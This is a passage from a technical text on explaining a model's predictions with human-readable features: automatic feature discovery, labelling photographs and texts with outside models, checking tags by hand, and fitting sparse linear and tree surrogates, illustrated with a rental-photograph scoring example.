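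The steps so far have not used the outcome. A Lasso regression now predicts it from the features, with the penalty set so that exactly 20 features keep a nonzero weight. For each of these, GPT-4o reads ten texts that activate the feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly, then proposes a name such as "mentions being surprised or shocked". It makes three attempts, and the researchers keep the name that best separates 200 sample texts. Finally, a smaller language model tags new texts using only the name, and a regression on those tags tests whether the named feature predicts the outcome. This last test doesn't use the autoencoder, so it amounts to an extended table with a language model as h.

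Testing the name separately is necessary, because much can go missing between a feature and its name. Suppose the outcome runs from 0 to 1, and define separation as the gap in average outcome between cases with and without a property. Movva and colleagues prove that

|separation by name − separation by feature| ≤ (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(p, q).

Precision is how often the feature is active when the name applies, and recall is how often the name applies when the feature is active. The share of cases where the name does not apply is p, and the share where the feature is not active is q. In the rental example, the gap of 17 points is 0.17, and 30 per cent of photographs have a pool. If a discovered feature had the same gap and frequency, and its name had a precision and recall of 0.9, the bound would be 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14. The guaranteed separation for the name would then be only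 0.03. In a trial on restaurant reviews, each feature had ten candidate names. The best names for all the features together explained 76 per cent of the variation in star ratings, and the worst explained 61 per cent.

Movva and colleagues used HypotheSAEs to find features that predict clicks from headlines, ratings from restaurant reviews, and the speaker's party from speeches in the US Congress. Of 60 named features, 45 were statistically significant on new data. HypoGeniC, which shows a language model labelled examples and asks it for hypotheses, produced 20 significant hypotheses. On the speeches, HypotheSAEs took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, while HypoGeniC took more than nine hours and cost $11.02.

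Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, adapted the method to choices between two chatbot answers, which companies use to train their models. They subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's, so that the features described how the answers differed. There were 32 features, about four of them active for each pair. GPT-5 named them, and the researchers discarded any name that didn't correlate significantly with its feature on 300 further pairs. They then fitted

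P(first answer preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ),

where z is the feature, ℓ is the difference in length between the answers, and σ converts the sum into a probability.

Across seven datasets, the features predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.67, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model, which is a neural network trained to predict such choices, reached 0.77. On LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. When the researchers reversed the votes on 1,000 pairs with this feature, the safety test score of a reward model trained on the data rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent. This is good evidence that the feature affected what the model learned.

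Movva and colleagues also compared their features with those a language model proposed in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. Across five datasets, 43 of their 50 top features were significant, against 28 of the model's 50. The model's features tended to be broader, and none captured the LMArena users' preference for unsafe answers. But they did better on one dataset when both sets were in the same regression, and Movva and colleagues suggest that the methods can complement each other. The teams behind the discovery methods ran both comparisons. HypoGeniC used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and current models would probably propose better features.

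HypotheSAEs explains clicks, ratings and party membership, and *What's in My Human Feedback?* explains people's judgements, but neither explains a model's predictions. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) comes closer by comparing what models write. It finds, for example, that Grok-4 offers further help more often than GPT-5. Peng and colleagues list explaining a model's predictions among future uses. This only requires replacing the clicks or votes with f(x), but forgetting to do so would be a serious mistake. If the rental company used bookings as the outcome, it would learn what guests like, not what raises its scoring model's predictions. Because the embedding comes from an outside model, the features describe the texts, not the inner workings of f.

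### Overlaps, restatements and omissions

Suppose the tags for "pool" and "blue water" always agree, and photographs with both score 17 points higher. A linear surrogate can give 17 points to "pool" and none to "blue water", or 8.5 to each, or 30 to one and −13 to the other. All of these fit equally well, so the individual weights can't be interpreted. Longer lists of features are more likely to contain overlaps like this. On one of the feedback datasets, going from 32 features to 128 raised the number of distinct features only from 24 to 72. Across all seven datasets, the larger lists predicted people's choices no better.

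One can drop one of the overlapping columns or combine them into a broader one, sometimes called a metafeature. Broden+, a revised version of Broden, merges very similar concepts. But merging can hide opposite effects. If high prices lower ratings and low prices raise them, a feature for "mentions price" may show no association with ratings. Effects can also cancel out across groups of cases, as when pools help in summer and hurt in winter. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) addresses this by taking into account properties the researcher names, which could include the season, when selecting features.

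Features can also be too close to the outcome being predicted. HypoGeniC slightly beat HypotheSAEs at predicting restaurant ratings, explaining 78 per cent of the variation against 76. But one of its strongest features was "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which restates a low rating. HypotheSAEs has this problem too, since its list includes extreme enthusiasm. Similarly, if an outside model tagged the rental photographs as "attractive", the surrogate would have excellent fidelity without teaching the owner anything.

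An omitted feature passes its influence to whatever is associated with it. Suppose the scoring model adds 20 points for sunshine and nothing for a pool, and that 80 per cent of the pool photographs are sunny but only 30 per cent of the others. If the table has no column for sunshine, the weight on "pool" will be

0 + 20 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 10 points.

A feature can appear to matter only because it goes with another feature that was left out of the regression. Movva, Milli and colleagues included length in theirs because people often prefer longer answers, and features that merely go with length would otherwise appear to matter. They also found that mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points in one dataset, even though three quarters of its annotators placed themselves at the political centre or left. After reading the examples, they concluded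 that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the questions, so the missing feature was relevance. In a dataset of speeches to Congress, the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" predicted a Republican speaker, probably because Republicans held the majority at the time and ran the chamber's business.

The columns worth adding are for properties that the model might respond to independently. Adding every conceivable column doesn't solve the problem, because near-identical columns just split the credit for a prediction.

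### A checklist for each feature

1. Could two people tag the same cases from a one-sentence definition and mostly agree? If not, rewrite the definition or drop the feature.
2. Is it present in some cases and absent in others, with enough of each? Broden required ten images per label and Broden+ twenty. Drop anything rarer.
3. Can someone tag it without making the judgement that the model makes? Drop "attractive" and keep "unmade bed".
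4. Does another column have nearly the same tags? Keep the clearer one, or merge them after checking that their associations with the score run in the same direction.
5. If the explanation will claim use, can a simple classifier find the feature in the explained model's internal numbers? If it can't, or if nobody has access to them, claim only an association.
6. Does the feature still predict f(x) on cases that played no part in choosing it? With 20 candidates, Movva and colleagues divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 20. Drop features that fail, except those a reader has asked about, such as race, and report that the test found no association.
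7. Does its weight hold up when the table includes its likeliest companion, such as sunshine for pools? If not, keep the companion in the table.
8. Does the list the reader will see have more than about 16 features? Remove the ones whose loss costs the least fidelity, and don't go above 32.

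## Labelling the data with an outside model

Once the rental company has its list of features, such as pools and sea views, it needs a value for each feature in each of the 1,000 photographs. Many models can supply these values, but depending on the model, a value of 0.3 can be a probability, a similarity, or the confidence score for a box drawn around an object. Readers need to know which it is to interpret the surrogate's weights.

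### Class probabilities from an image classifier

MobileNet computes a raw score for each of its 1,000 classes, s₁ to s₁₀₀₀, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

Every score appears in the denominator, so an umbrella can lower the probability of "patio". Suppose only two scores are large enough to matter, 3 for "patio" and 1 for "umbrella". The probability of "patio" is then 0.88. If a bigger umbrella raises the second score to 3, the probability of "patio" falls to 0.5, although its own score is still 3. Keras, a software library that includes a pretrained MobileNet, can return the raw scores instead. They make a better feature when several objects may be present.

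Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the 50,000 pictures that researchers use to test ImageNet classifiers. A third of the pictures show objects from more than one class, and 3.8 per cent show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. Softmax still divides the full probability among the classes when a picture contains none of them.

MobileNet also makes many mistakes by current standards. TensorFlow's *Module* page for the original version gives an accuracy of 70.6 per cent on ImageNet, and Keras lists a later version, MobileNetV3, at 75.6 per cent. EVA-02, a much larger classifier, reached 91.3 per cent on the original labels in Volkov and colleagues' tests. A small classifier costs almost nothing to run, but it can only assign ImageNet's classes, and the rental company needs a model that accepts the company's own words.

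### Phrases, boxes and questions

CLIP accepts any phrase. It consists of an image network E_X and a text network E_T, which turn a picture x and a phrase t into lists of numbers of the same length. The feature is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which measures how nearly they point in the same direction:

z = E_X(x) · E_T(t) / (‖E_X(x)‖ ‖E_T(t)‖).

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. With lists of only two numbers, a photograph at (3, 4) and the phrase "a swimming pool" at (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. The phrase "a ski lift" at (4, −3) has a similarity of 0 with the same photograph.

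Grounding DINO takes a picture and a phrase and returns boxes around the matching objects, each with a confidence score. The pool tag is 1 if any box scores above a chosen threshold. Someone can look at the boxes and quickly see that the "pool" in photograph 212 is a blue awning.

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question, such as "Does this photograph show a swimming pool?", and writes an answer. Asking about each feature directly is better than having the model describe the picture and then searching the description. *ConceptScope* (2025) tried descriptions and found that they covered a picture's general character but often left out the specific attribute needed.

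Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared all three approaches with human labels. They used LLaVA-Phi3, a small vision-language model, for the yes-or-no questions. The table gives average precision (the share of positive labels that are right) and recall (the share of true cases found):

| Tool | Celebrity faces | Birds | Computer-drawn shapes |
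|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.32 / 0.30 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.18 / 0.64 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.13 |

Grounding DINO was excellent on birds and poor on faces, so a tool's good results on someone else's pictures are a poor guide to how it will do on rental photographs. Debole and colleagues suspect that the drawn shapes were too unlike the pictures the models had learned from. All three tools are now old, and the table is better evidence of how much results vary than of what a current model can do.

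A few hundred hand labels can improve a weak tagger considerably. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) kept CLIP's image network but used a Gaussian process instead of comparing each picture with a phrase. This statistical method predicts a picture's label from hand-labelled pictures with similar embeddings and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. With labels on 340 pictures, its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.69 for faces and 0.67 for skin lesions, compared with 0.55 and 0.42 for a method that used CLIP's raw similarities. With embeddings from another image network, DINOv3, an ordinary linear classifier did as well as the Gaussian process on both datasets, so the simpler method is worth trying first.

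### How well current models label pictures

Volkov and colleagues also tested recent models against their corrected ImageNet labels. Each model had to name one of the 1,000 classes, and its answer counted as correct if that class was in the picture. GPT-5.4 scored 77.6 per cent, and Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model that anyone can download, scored 77.0 per cent. The largest version of SigLIP 2, which matches pictures with phrases as CLIP does, scored 89.0 per cent, and EVA-02 91.4 per cent.

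Picking one name out of 1,000 is much harder than saying whether there is a pool, so the scores understate how well these models would do on the company's question. The scores still suggest that a big general-purpose model isn't automatically the best labeller. All the models did worse on toys, drawings and other imitations, a category that might include a mural of a swimming pool.

Questions about an object's attributes are harder for models than questions about its presence. *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) tests models on several pictures at a time. GPT-5 scored 78.4 per cent on whether objects were present but 57.8 per cent on their attributes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75.4 and 57.9 per cent. Newer models have replaced both, but a tag for "clean pool" probably still needs more checking than one for "pool".

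### Labelling text

The older way to label text is to fine-tune BERT, which means training it further, with an output layer, on hundreds or thousands of texts that people have marked as angry or not. If e is BERT's list of numbers for the whole passage, the output is

P(angry) = σ(w · e + b),

where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ again turns the sum into a probability. Every new feature needs its own labelled examples. The effort can still pay off, since Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, cites studies in which fine-tuned models beat prompted ones on specialised material.

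*ExpBERT* (Murty, Koh and Liang, 2020) defines each feature with a sentence. It uses a version of BERT trained to judge whether one text entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. To find married couples in news text, the researchers wrote 40 statements, such as that the two people went on a honeymoon, and ran BERT on each passage with each statement. Each statement took about a minute to write.

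Murty and colleagues could keep either BERT's full list of 768 numbers for each statement or just the probability of entailment. A classifier with the full lists had an F1 score of 63.5, compared with 58.4 with the probabilities and 52.9 without any statements. But the full lists still scored 56.4 when random words replaced words in the statements, so part of their advantage evidently did not come from the statements' meaning. For an explanation, the single probability is better despite its lower score, because a reader can at least connect it with the statement.

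Today a large language model can apply a codebook, a written set of definitions and rules of the kind social scientists give to human coders. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested this on yes-or-no labels from 14 political science studies. The three of them and 13 language models labelled 100 texts per study from the same codebooks. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

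α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

In the seven studies where people agreed more, alpha averaged 0.61 between people and 0.47 to 0.64 between people and each model, excluding Mistral 7B, the oldest and weakest model. In the other seven, it averaged 0.28 between people and 0.29 to 0.44 between people and models. The human coders had no training or practice round, so a trained team would probably have set a higher standard.

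The choice of feature matters at least as much as the choice of model. Alpha between the human coders was 0.87 for negative campaigning but −0.02 for emotive rhetoric, which is no better than chance. People may also disagree about a feature like "sounds angry". If careful readers can't agree on which texts have a property, measuring how accurately a model detects it makes little sense.

Haman reports much higher agreement. The best low-cost models matched the reference labels on 97 to 99 per cent of 1,000 short posts about research, sorted into five categories that included praise and sarcasm. But language models had written the posts, and Haman kept a post only if three leading models gave it the same label. This removes most ambiguous cases, the kind on which coders in the political science studies disagreed. Even on the remaining posts, small models that run on an ordinary computer can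 fail badly. Llama 3.2 3B matched the reference labels on only 4 per cent of the posts with difficult sarcasm.

### Writing the question

Improving the codebook can help more than using a better model. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the definition for texts about an adversary's domestic politics, spelled out what to include and exclude, and added guidance for mixed cases. Agreement between the human coders (alpha) rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved too. Two small models got worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were too complicated for them.

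"Does this photograph show a swimming pool?" leaves a lot open. A usable version might read:

*Answer "pool" if a swimming pool is noticeable at first glance, indoors or outdoors, with or without water. Do not count hot tubs, paddling pools, or pictures of pools. If you cannot tell, answer "unclear".*

The words "at first glance" address a problem that Volkov and colleagues had. They first asked annotators to label every visible object, but whether an annotator labelled an object a few dozen pixels wide depended on how hard that person looked. They switched to objects that stand out on first viewing. They also had to decide how to treat toys and reflections, and they kept revising their rules as new cases turned up. The rental company can expect the same, so it should test its wording on a small random sample before labelling everything.

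Nakamura and colleagues suggest running several models on further cases and reading those where the models' labels differ. In their studies, the labels differed roughly three times as much on texts that people had also disagreed on. The company can use these cases to improve the wording, then run the final version on all 1,000 photographs.

Some photographs will stay unclear, and counting them all as "no pool" hides that uncertainty. If 280 of 1,000 photographs clearly show a pool and 40 are unclear, the share with pools is between 28 and 32 per cent. The company can fit the surrogate once with the unclear photographs counted as "no pool" and once with them counted as "pool", to see whether the explanation changes.

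### Numbers or yes and no

CLIP and Grounding DINO return numbers, which the company can keep or convert to 0 or 1. Keeping them preserves the difference between an obvious pool and a doubtful one, but a property owner will understand "18 points for a pool" far more easily than "18 points for each 0.1 of similarity". A probability is easier to interpret than a similarity if it is *calibrated*, meaning that about 70 per cent of the photographs with a probability near 0.7 really show a pool. In the 2026 tests by Debole and colleagues, the calibration error (0 is perfect) was 0.77 to 0.89 for the method with raw CLIP similarities and 0.02 to 0.04 for the Gaussian process.

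A photograph gets a tag when its similarity to the phrase passes a threshold. A lower threshold finds more pools but also mistakes more awnings for pools. Each phrase needs its own threshold, because a similarity of 0.25 may be high for one phrase and ordinary for another. The company should choose each threshold using one batch of hand-labelled photographs and measure the errors on a different batch, because a threshold tends to look more accurate on the photographs used to choose it.

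### Sending the requests

With 16 features and 1,000 photographs, asking about each feature separately takes 16,000 calls to the model. Asking about all 16 in one call per photograph takes only 1,000, but one answer may then influence the next. The company can try both methods on 100 photographs and use the cheaper one if the answers match. With text, cost is rarely a reason to use a less careful method. Haman found that several of the best models could label 50,000 short posts for a few dollars.

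Putting several pictures in one request carries a bigger risk. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) sent ImageNet pictures singly and in tens. GPT-4o did about equally well both ways, but the accuracy of LLaVA-OneVision fell from 52 to 35 per cent when the pictures were sent in tens. When all ten pictures came from the same class, even GPT-4o's accuracy on the original labels changed, rising from 76 to 86 per cent, because models tend to give every picture in such a group the same label. This tendency would do harm if the company sent ten photographs of one villa together and the model tagged the bedrooms "pool" as well. Sending one photograph per request avoids this, and shuffling the photographs reduces it.

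The form of the answer also affects accuracy. Qwen3-VL was right 72 per cent of the time when it answered with class names and 57 per cent when it had to give code numbers. It also gave names that weren't on the list for about a tenth of the pictures. Software that looks only for the word "pool" will record any unexpected answer as 0, so someone should count these answers and read a few.

A record of the labelling should include the exact model version, the full prompt, the settings, the date and the raw answers. Haman notes that companies routinely update or withdraw the models they offer online, and Volkov and colleagues note that the outputs of the closed models they used can't be repeated. Keeping a copy of a downloaded model avoids most of these problems. Nakamura and colleagues found that recent downloadable models of medium or large size agreed with people about as well as the commercial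 ones did.

### Checking the labels by hand

Published accuracy figures can help to choose a labeller, but only a check on the company's own photographs shows how well it works there. Suppose two employees label a random sample of 200 photographs and compare their labels with the tags:

| | Pool | No pool |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged 1 | 48 | 7 |
| Tagged 0 | 12 | 133 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the tagger finds, here 48 of 60, or 80 per cent. *Specificity* is the share of cases without the feature that it leaves untagged, here 133 of 140, or 95 per cent. Overall accuracy would not show the difference. In this sample, a tagger that never found a pool would still be right 70 per cent of the time.

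Sixty pools are not many, so the estimate of 80 per cent is uncertain. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range for a share p of n cases:

(p + c²/2n ± c√(p(1 − p)/n + c²/4n²)) / (1 + c²/n),

with c = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. For p = 0.8 and n = 60, the interval runs from about 68 to 88 per cent. With four times as many pools and the same share found, it would be about half as wide, from 74 to 85 per cent. For specificity, the 140 photographs without a pool give an interval of about 90 to 98 per cent. Both rates matter later, because missed pools and false tags distort the surrogate's weights.

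A random sample contains few examples of a rare feature. Checking equal numbers of tagged and untagged cases can find more, but the counts then need scaling up to the full size of each group. Say the company checks 100 of its 300 tagged photographs and finds 90 pools, and checks 100 of the 700 untagged ones and finds 5. The unscaled counts give a sensitivity of 90/95, or 95 per cent. Scaled up, they give about 270 tagged pools and 35 missed ones, so sensitivity is about 270/305, or 89 per cent.

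*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) reports a check of this kind on language models that judged whether claims had support. The check used equal numbers of claims that Gemini 3 Flash had called supported and unsupported. One person labelled a sample of 101. Gemini had flagged all 46 claims that this person judged unsupported, along with 5 of the 55 they judged supported. GPT-5.2 agreed with the same person on 94 per cent of claims, but with a second person, who labelled a different sample, on only 82 per cent. It had flagged 12 claims that the second person accepted, apparently because it applied a rule about overstatement more strictly. The company should have both employees label some of the same photographs, to see how much the two differ before it attributes disagreements to the tagger.

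Human labels can also be wrong. Kisel and colleagues asked trained annotators to recheck difficult pictures on which GPT-4o disagreed with their labels. In about half the cases, the annotators adopted GPT-4o's label or added it to their own. Reviewing disagreements is therefore worthwhile, although it can't reveal photographs that the employees and the tagger mislabelled in the same way. The employees should first label the photographs without seeing the tags. Haman cites an experiment in which suggestions from a language model shifted people's labels and made the model look more accurate than it was.

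### Keeping the two models apart

The outside model should never receive the explained model's prediction. For example, 200 photographs might each contain a patch of blue that could be a pool, with half the photographs scored 70 and half scored 40. A tagger given the scores might label only the high-scoring ones "pool", since pools go with attractive villas. The table would then show a 30-point difference for pools among these photographs, even if the scoring model didn't use the blue patch at all. The tag would be h(x, f(x)) instead of h(x), and the surrogate would be predicting the score partly from itself.

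Scores can leak in less obvious ways, such as through file names or a spreadsheet sorted from best to worst. If the company sends sorted photographs in groups of ten, the outside model's tendency to label a whole group alike could create an association with the score. People can also leak the scores by trying different wordings and thresholds until the surrogate fits well. They should use the hand-labelled photographs to choose the wording and thresholds before anyone compares the tags with the scores.

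The scoring model and the tagger can also be linked less visibly, because they learned from the same data or contain the same part. Many vision-language models reuse an existing image network. Kisel and colleagues list SigLIP inside both PaliGemma 2 and LLaVA-OneVision, and SigLIP 2 inside Qwen3-VL. Suppose the scoring model and the tagger both use SigLIP, and SigLIP represents blue awnings much like water. The scoring model may then raise the scores of photographs with awnings, while the tagger labels the awnings as pools. "Pool" would predict the scores very well, and no one could tell from the surrogate's high fidelity that some of the pools were awnings.

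It is unclear how often this happens. In Kisel and colleagues' tests, classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels did well and badly on much the same classes, but the vision-language models differed more from the other models, even though several contained SigLIP or SigLIP 2. A second tagger with a different image network is a useful precaution, but agreement between two taggers doesn't prove that a label is right. Volkov and colleagues paired GPT-5.4 with SigLIP 2 because the two tend to make different mistakes, and when both gave a picture the same label, that label was still wrong about 5 per cent of the time. The makers of closed models such as GPT-4o don't disclose which image network they use, so the company can't rule out an overlap with its own model. The hand-labelled photographs are the best protection, provided the employees worked from the pictures alone.

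## Fitting one explanation for the whole model

The rental company now has a checked tag for every feature in each of its 1,000 photographs. To explain the scoring model as a whole, it can fit one surrogate g to the full table:

1. Run the scoring model f on every photograph and save the number it returns. Rounding the scores to "high" and "low" would throw information away.
2. Join the scores to the tags by file number. Pasting two columns side by side is risky, because one missing row shifts every score below it.
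3. Set aside some of the rows, say 300. All the photographs of one villa should go into the same part. Otherwise the 300 will include near-copies of photographs used for fitting, and fidelity will look better than it is.
4. Fit g to the other 700 rows, so that it predicts the scores from the tags.
5. Measure fidelity on the 300 rows.

The target in step 4 is always f(x), even for photographs that the model scored badly, and never the guests' ratings.

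If f returns numbers, the usual measure of fidelity is

R² = 1 − Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(zᵢ))² / Σ (f(xᵢ) − f̄)²,

where f̄ is the average score. R² is 1 when g matches every score and 0 when g does no better than giving every photograph the average. On held-out rows it can even be negative. If f returns labels, fidelity is the share of cases for which g returns the same label. Hall (2018), in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, recommends always reporting a measure of this kind with a surrogate tree, because theory offers few guarantees that the tree represents the model.

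### Pools and blue areas

The next calculation uses an invented scoring rule, with scores from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100. The model returns 0.8 if a large area of the photograph is blue and 0.3 if not, but the company doesn't know this. Blue areas are common in pool photographs and also occur in others, which show sea, sky or awnings:

| | Large blue area (score 0.8) | No large blue area (score 0.3) | Average score |
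|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 240 | 60 | 0.70 |
| No pool | 140 | 560 | 0.40 |

The average for pool photographs is (240 × 0.8 + 60 × 0.3)/300 = 0.70. A regression with the pool tag as its only feature gives each row of the table its average:

g = 0.40 + 0.30 × pool.

To find R², compare two variances. The scores take two values 0.5 apart, and 38 per cent of them are high, so their variance is 0.38 × 0.62 × 0.5² = 0.0589. The surrogate's values are 0.30 apart, and 30 per cent are high, which gives 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.0189. R² is 0.0189/0.0589, or about 0.32. (For simplicity, this uses all 1,000 rows. Held-out rows would give roughly the same figure.)

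If the company adds a column for "large blue area", the regression becomes

g = 0.30 + 0.50 × blue + 0 × pool,

and R² rises to 1. The weight for "pool" falls to 0 because, among photographs with a large blue area, those with and without pools all score 0.8, and among the rest they all score 0.3.

The company could tell from the first regression's low R² that something was missing, but not what it was. A missing feature won't always produce a low R². Suppose 98 per cent of the pool photographs and only 2 per cent of the others had a large blue area. "Pool" alone would then have an R² of 0.91, even though the model still responded only to blue. Even the second regression's perfect fit doesn't prove that the model uses blue areas, since any column with the same tags would fit equally well. Editing the photographs is a better test.

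How faithful the surrogate looks also depends on the measure. If the company calls scores above 0.5 "high", the pool surrogate agrees with the model on 240 + 560 = 800 photographs, or 80 per cent. A surrogate that called every photograph "low" would already agree on 62 per cent, so the 80 per cent is less impressive than it looks next to an R² of 0.32. Any fidelity figure for labels should be reported with the agreement rate for a surrogate that always gives the most common label.

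### A short formula or a small tree

With dozens of candidate tags, the company needs a fit that leaves most of them out. A sparse linear surrogate minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − b₀ − Σⱼ bⱼzᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |bⱼ|.

The first part is the average squared gap between the model's scores and the surrogate's, where zᵢⱼ is tag j of photograph i and bⱼ is its weight. The second part is the Lasso's penalty on the size of the weights, and a larger λ sets more weights to exactly zero. The company can try several values of λ, using only the 700 fitting rows, and choose the largest one that lowers fidelity only slightly.

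The penalty also shrinks the weights that remain. In the regression on "pool" alone, λ = 0.042 cuts the weight from 0.30 to 0.20, and a λ of 0.126 or more removes the tag. The company should therefore use the penalty to choose the features, then refit those features without the penalty before telling an owner how many points are associated with a pool. If the model returns labels instead of scores, the company can use a logistic regression with the same penalty.

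A linear surrogate adds up separate contributions, so it can't capture a pool effect that occurs only in summer photographs unless someone adds a column for "pool and summer". A decision tree can represent such a combination directly. The algorithm tries every tag, splits the photographs by the one that most reduces the variance of f's scores, and repeats this within each group until the tree reaches a chosen depth. In the example, splitting by "pool" lowers the variance from 0.0589 to 0.0400, while splitting by "large blue area" lowers it to 0, so the tree splits by "large blue area" and stops. When f outputs labels instead of scores, the Gini index often replaces variance. It is 1 − Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of cases in a group with label k, and it equals 0 when all cases in the group have the same label.

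Trees can also miss features that matter only in combination. In the earlier example, where the output is 1 when two coin flips differ, splitting on either coin alone does not improve the prediction, so an algorithm that picks one split at a time has no basis for starting with either.

Hall writes that people reading a surrogate tree usually assume that features appearing often and near the top matter to the model, and that features directly above or below each other may interact. This worked in a simulation where the right answer depended on four inputs and eight others were noise, because the four inputs appeared prominently in the surrogate tree. But those features were inputs to the model. The rental company's model never received the tags, so a tag at the top of its surrogate tree shows only an association.

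### Grouping thousands of inputs

Some models have readable inputs but too many of them. A model might predict people's gender from the Facebook pages they like, with one input per page. A rule about a single page covers few people, so a short list of rules leaves most predictions unexplained. *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2021) groups such inputs into *metafeatures*, for example all pages about machine learning.

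They formed the groups automatically with non-negative matrix factorisation. This method approximates a large table X, with a row per person and a column per page, by the product of two smaller tables without negative numbers:

X ≈ LR.

R has one row per group, which shows how strongly each page belongs to that group. Ramon and colleagues put every page in its strongest group and then calculated what share of each person's likes fell into each group. They tried between 10 and 1,000 groups and kept the number that gave the best fidelity on separate validation data. They then used the model's predicted labels to fit a decision tree of at most five levels, or 32 rules.

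The models were logistic regressions with between 1,682 and 190,991 inputs, trained on nine datasets. Compared with trees that used the original inputs, trees that used metafeatures had higher fidelity on eight of the nine, by 6.05 percentage points on average across all nine. The table shows five of them. The first column of figures is the fidelity of always giving the commoner label, worked out from the share of positive labels in the data, which Ramon and colleagues matched when they set each model's threshold:

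| Dataset and prediction | Always the same label | Tree on original inputs | Tree on metafeatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr, popularity of pictures | 63.1% | 63.2% | 83.7% |
| Libimseti, gender of dating-site users | 55.5% | 77.2% | 94.5% |
| Facebook, gender | 67.6% | 75.1% | 81.7% |
| MovieLens 1M, gender | 71.7% | 75.5% | 78.9% |
| 20 Newsgroups, posts about atheism | 95.8% | 96.4% | 96.1% |

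On Flickr, the tree built on the original inputs had learned almost nothing, since giving every picture the same label would have done as well. On 20 Newsgroups, both trees look excellent only because the model labels so few posts as about atheism. Ramon and colleagues also calculated F1 scores against the model's predictions. F1 ignores the easy negative cases, and on this measure the two trees scored only 33 and 28 per cent.

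The average gain depends heavily on Flickr and Libimseti. The median gain is about 3 points, which is useful but much less striking. The Libimseti results are also inconsistent. One variant of the tree reportedly matched the true labels 99.6 per cent of the time and the model's labels 93.1 per cent of the time. If both figures are correct, the model must be right at least 92.7 per cent of the time, but its reported accuracy is 82.7 per cent.

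Groups made by experts did less well. On Facebook, their fidelity was 77.7 per cent, between the scores for the original inputs and the automatic groups. On MovieLens, it was 71.5 per cent, no better than always giving the same label. But the expert groups come with names, whereas someone has to work out what an automatic group means from its strongest members. Ramon and colleagues assumed the automatic groups were meaningful and didn't test this with readers.

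They also measured *stability*, which is whether a slightly different dataset produces the same explanation. They drew ten random samples from the training data, fitted a tree to each, and compared the sets of features, A and B, in every pair of trees:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Stability is the number of features the two trees share, divided by the number that appear in either. On the Facebook data, the average was 12 per cent for the original inputs, 19 per cent for the automatic groups and 50 per cent for the experts' groups. Stability generally fell as the number of groups rose, even where fidelity improved. The rental company can run the same check by resampling its villas. If "sea view" appears in only half of the resulting surrogates, an owner shouldn't spend money because of it.

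*Concept Tree* (Renard, Woloszko and colleagues, 2019) keeps the model's original inputs but groups them by concept. It uses a decision tree to explain a random forest that predicted from 134 monthly economic indicators whether US unemployment would fall. Economists had already sorted the indicators into eight concepts, such as the labour market and housing. Each node of the tree can test several indicators, but only from one concept, so the node can be named after that concept. With up to three tests per node, the tree had a fidelity of 76 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for TREPAN, an older method that can mix indicators from any group. With one test per node, it had 65 per cent and TREPAN had 74. The figures varied by several points between test runs, so they don't show which method is more faithful to the forest.

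Both methods improve the tree by making up extra cases where real data are scarce and running the model on them. The rental company can't do this with tags, because it can't turn a made-up row of tags into a photograph.

### What the labels leave unexplained

A low fidelity shows that the labels miss part of the model's behaviour. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *ELUDE*, developed a way to examine the missing part. It requires access to the network's internal numbers. Their explanation adds two sets of class scores:

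g(x) = W a(x) + V U r(x).

Here a(x) is the list of human-made labels for the picture, such as "bed" or "sky", and W holds their weights. The list r(x) contains the numbers in the network's last internal layer. U compresses them into a few unnamed features, and V holds the weights of those features.

Fitting both parts at once would be useless, because the second could copy the network's final layer and leave nothing for the labels to explain. Ramaswamy and colleagues first fit W, with a Lasso penalty, to predict the network's chosen class from the labels alone. They then keep W fixed and fit U and V to what the labels leave unexplained. There is less left to interpret when the second part needs fewer unnamed features.

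They tried this on an 18-layer network trained to recognise scenes, using 112 objects and parts that people had marked in the pictures. When the network only had to distinguish indoor from outdoor scenes, an explanation using six labels (sky, floor, tree, wall, building and ceiling) matched 95.7 per cent of its predictions. The estimated maximum for any explanation with those pictures, again found by retraining the final layer, was 97.7 per cent.

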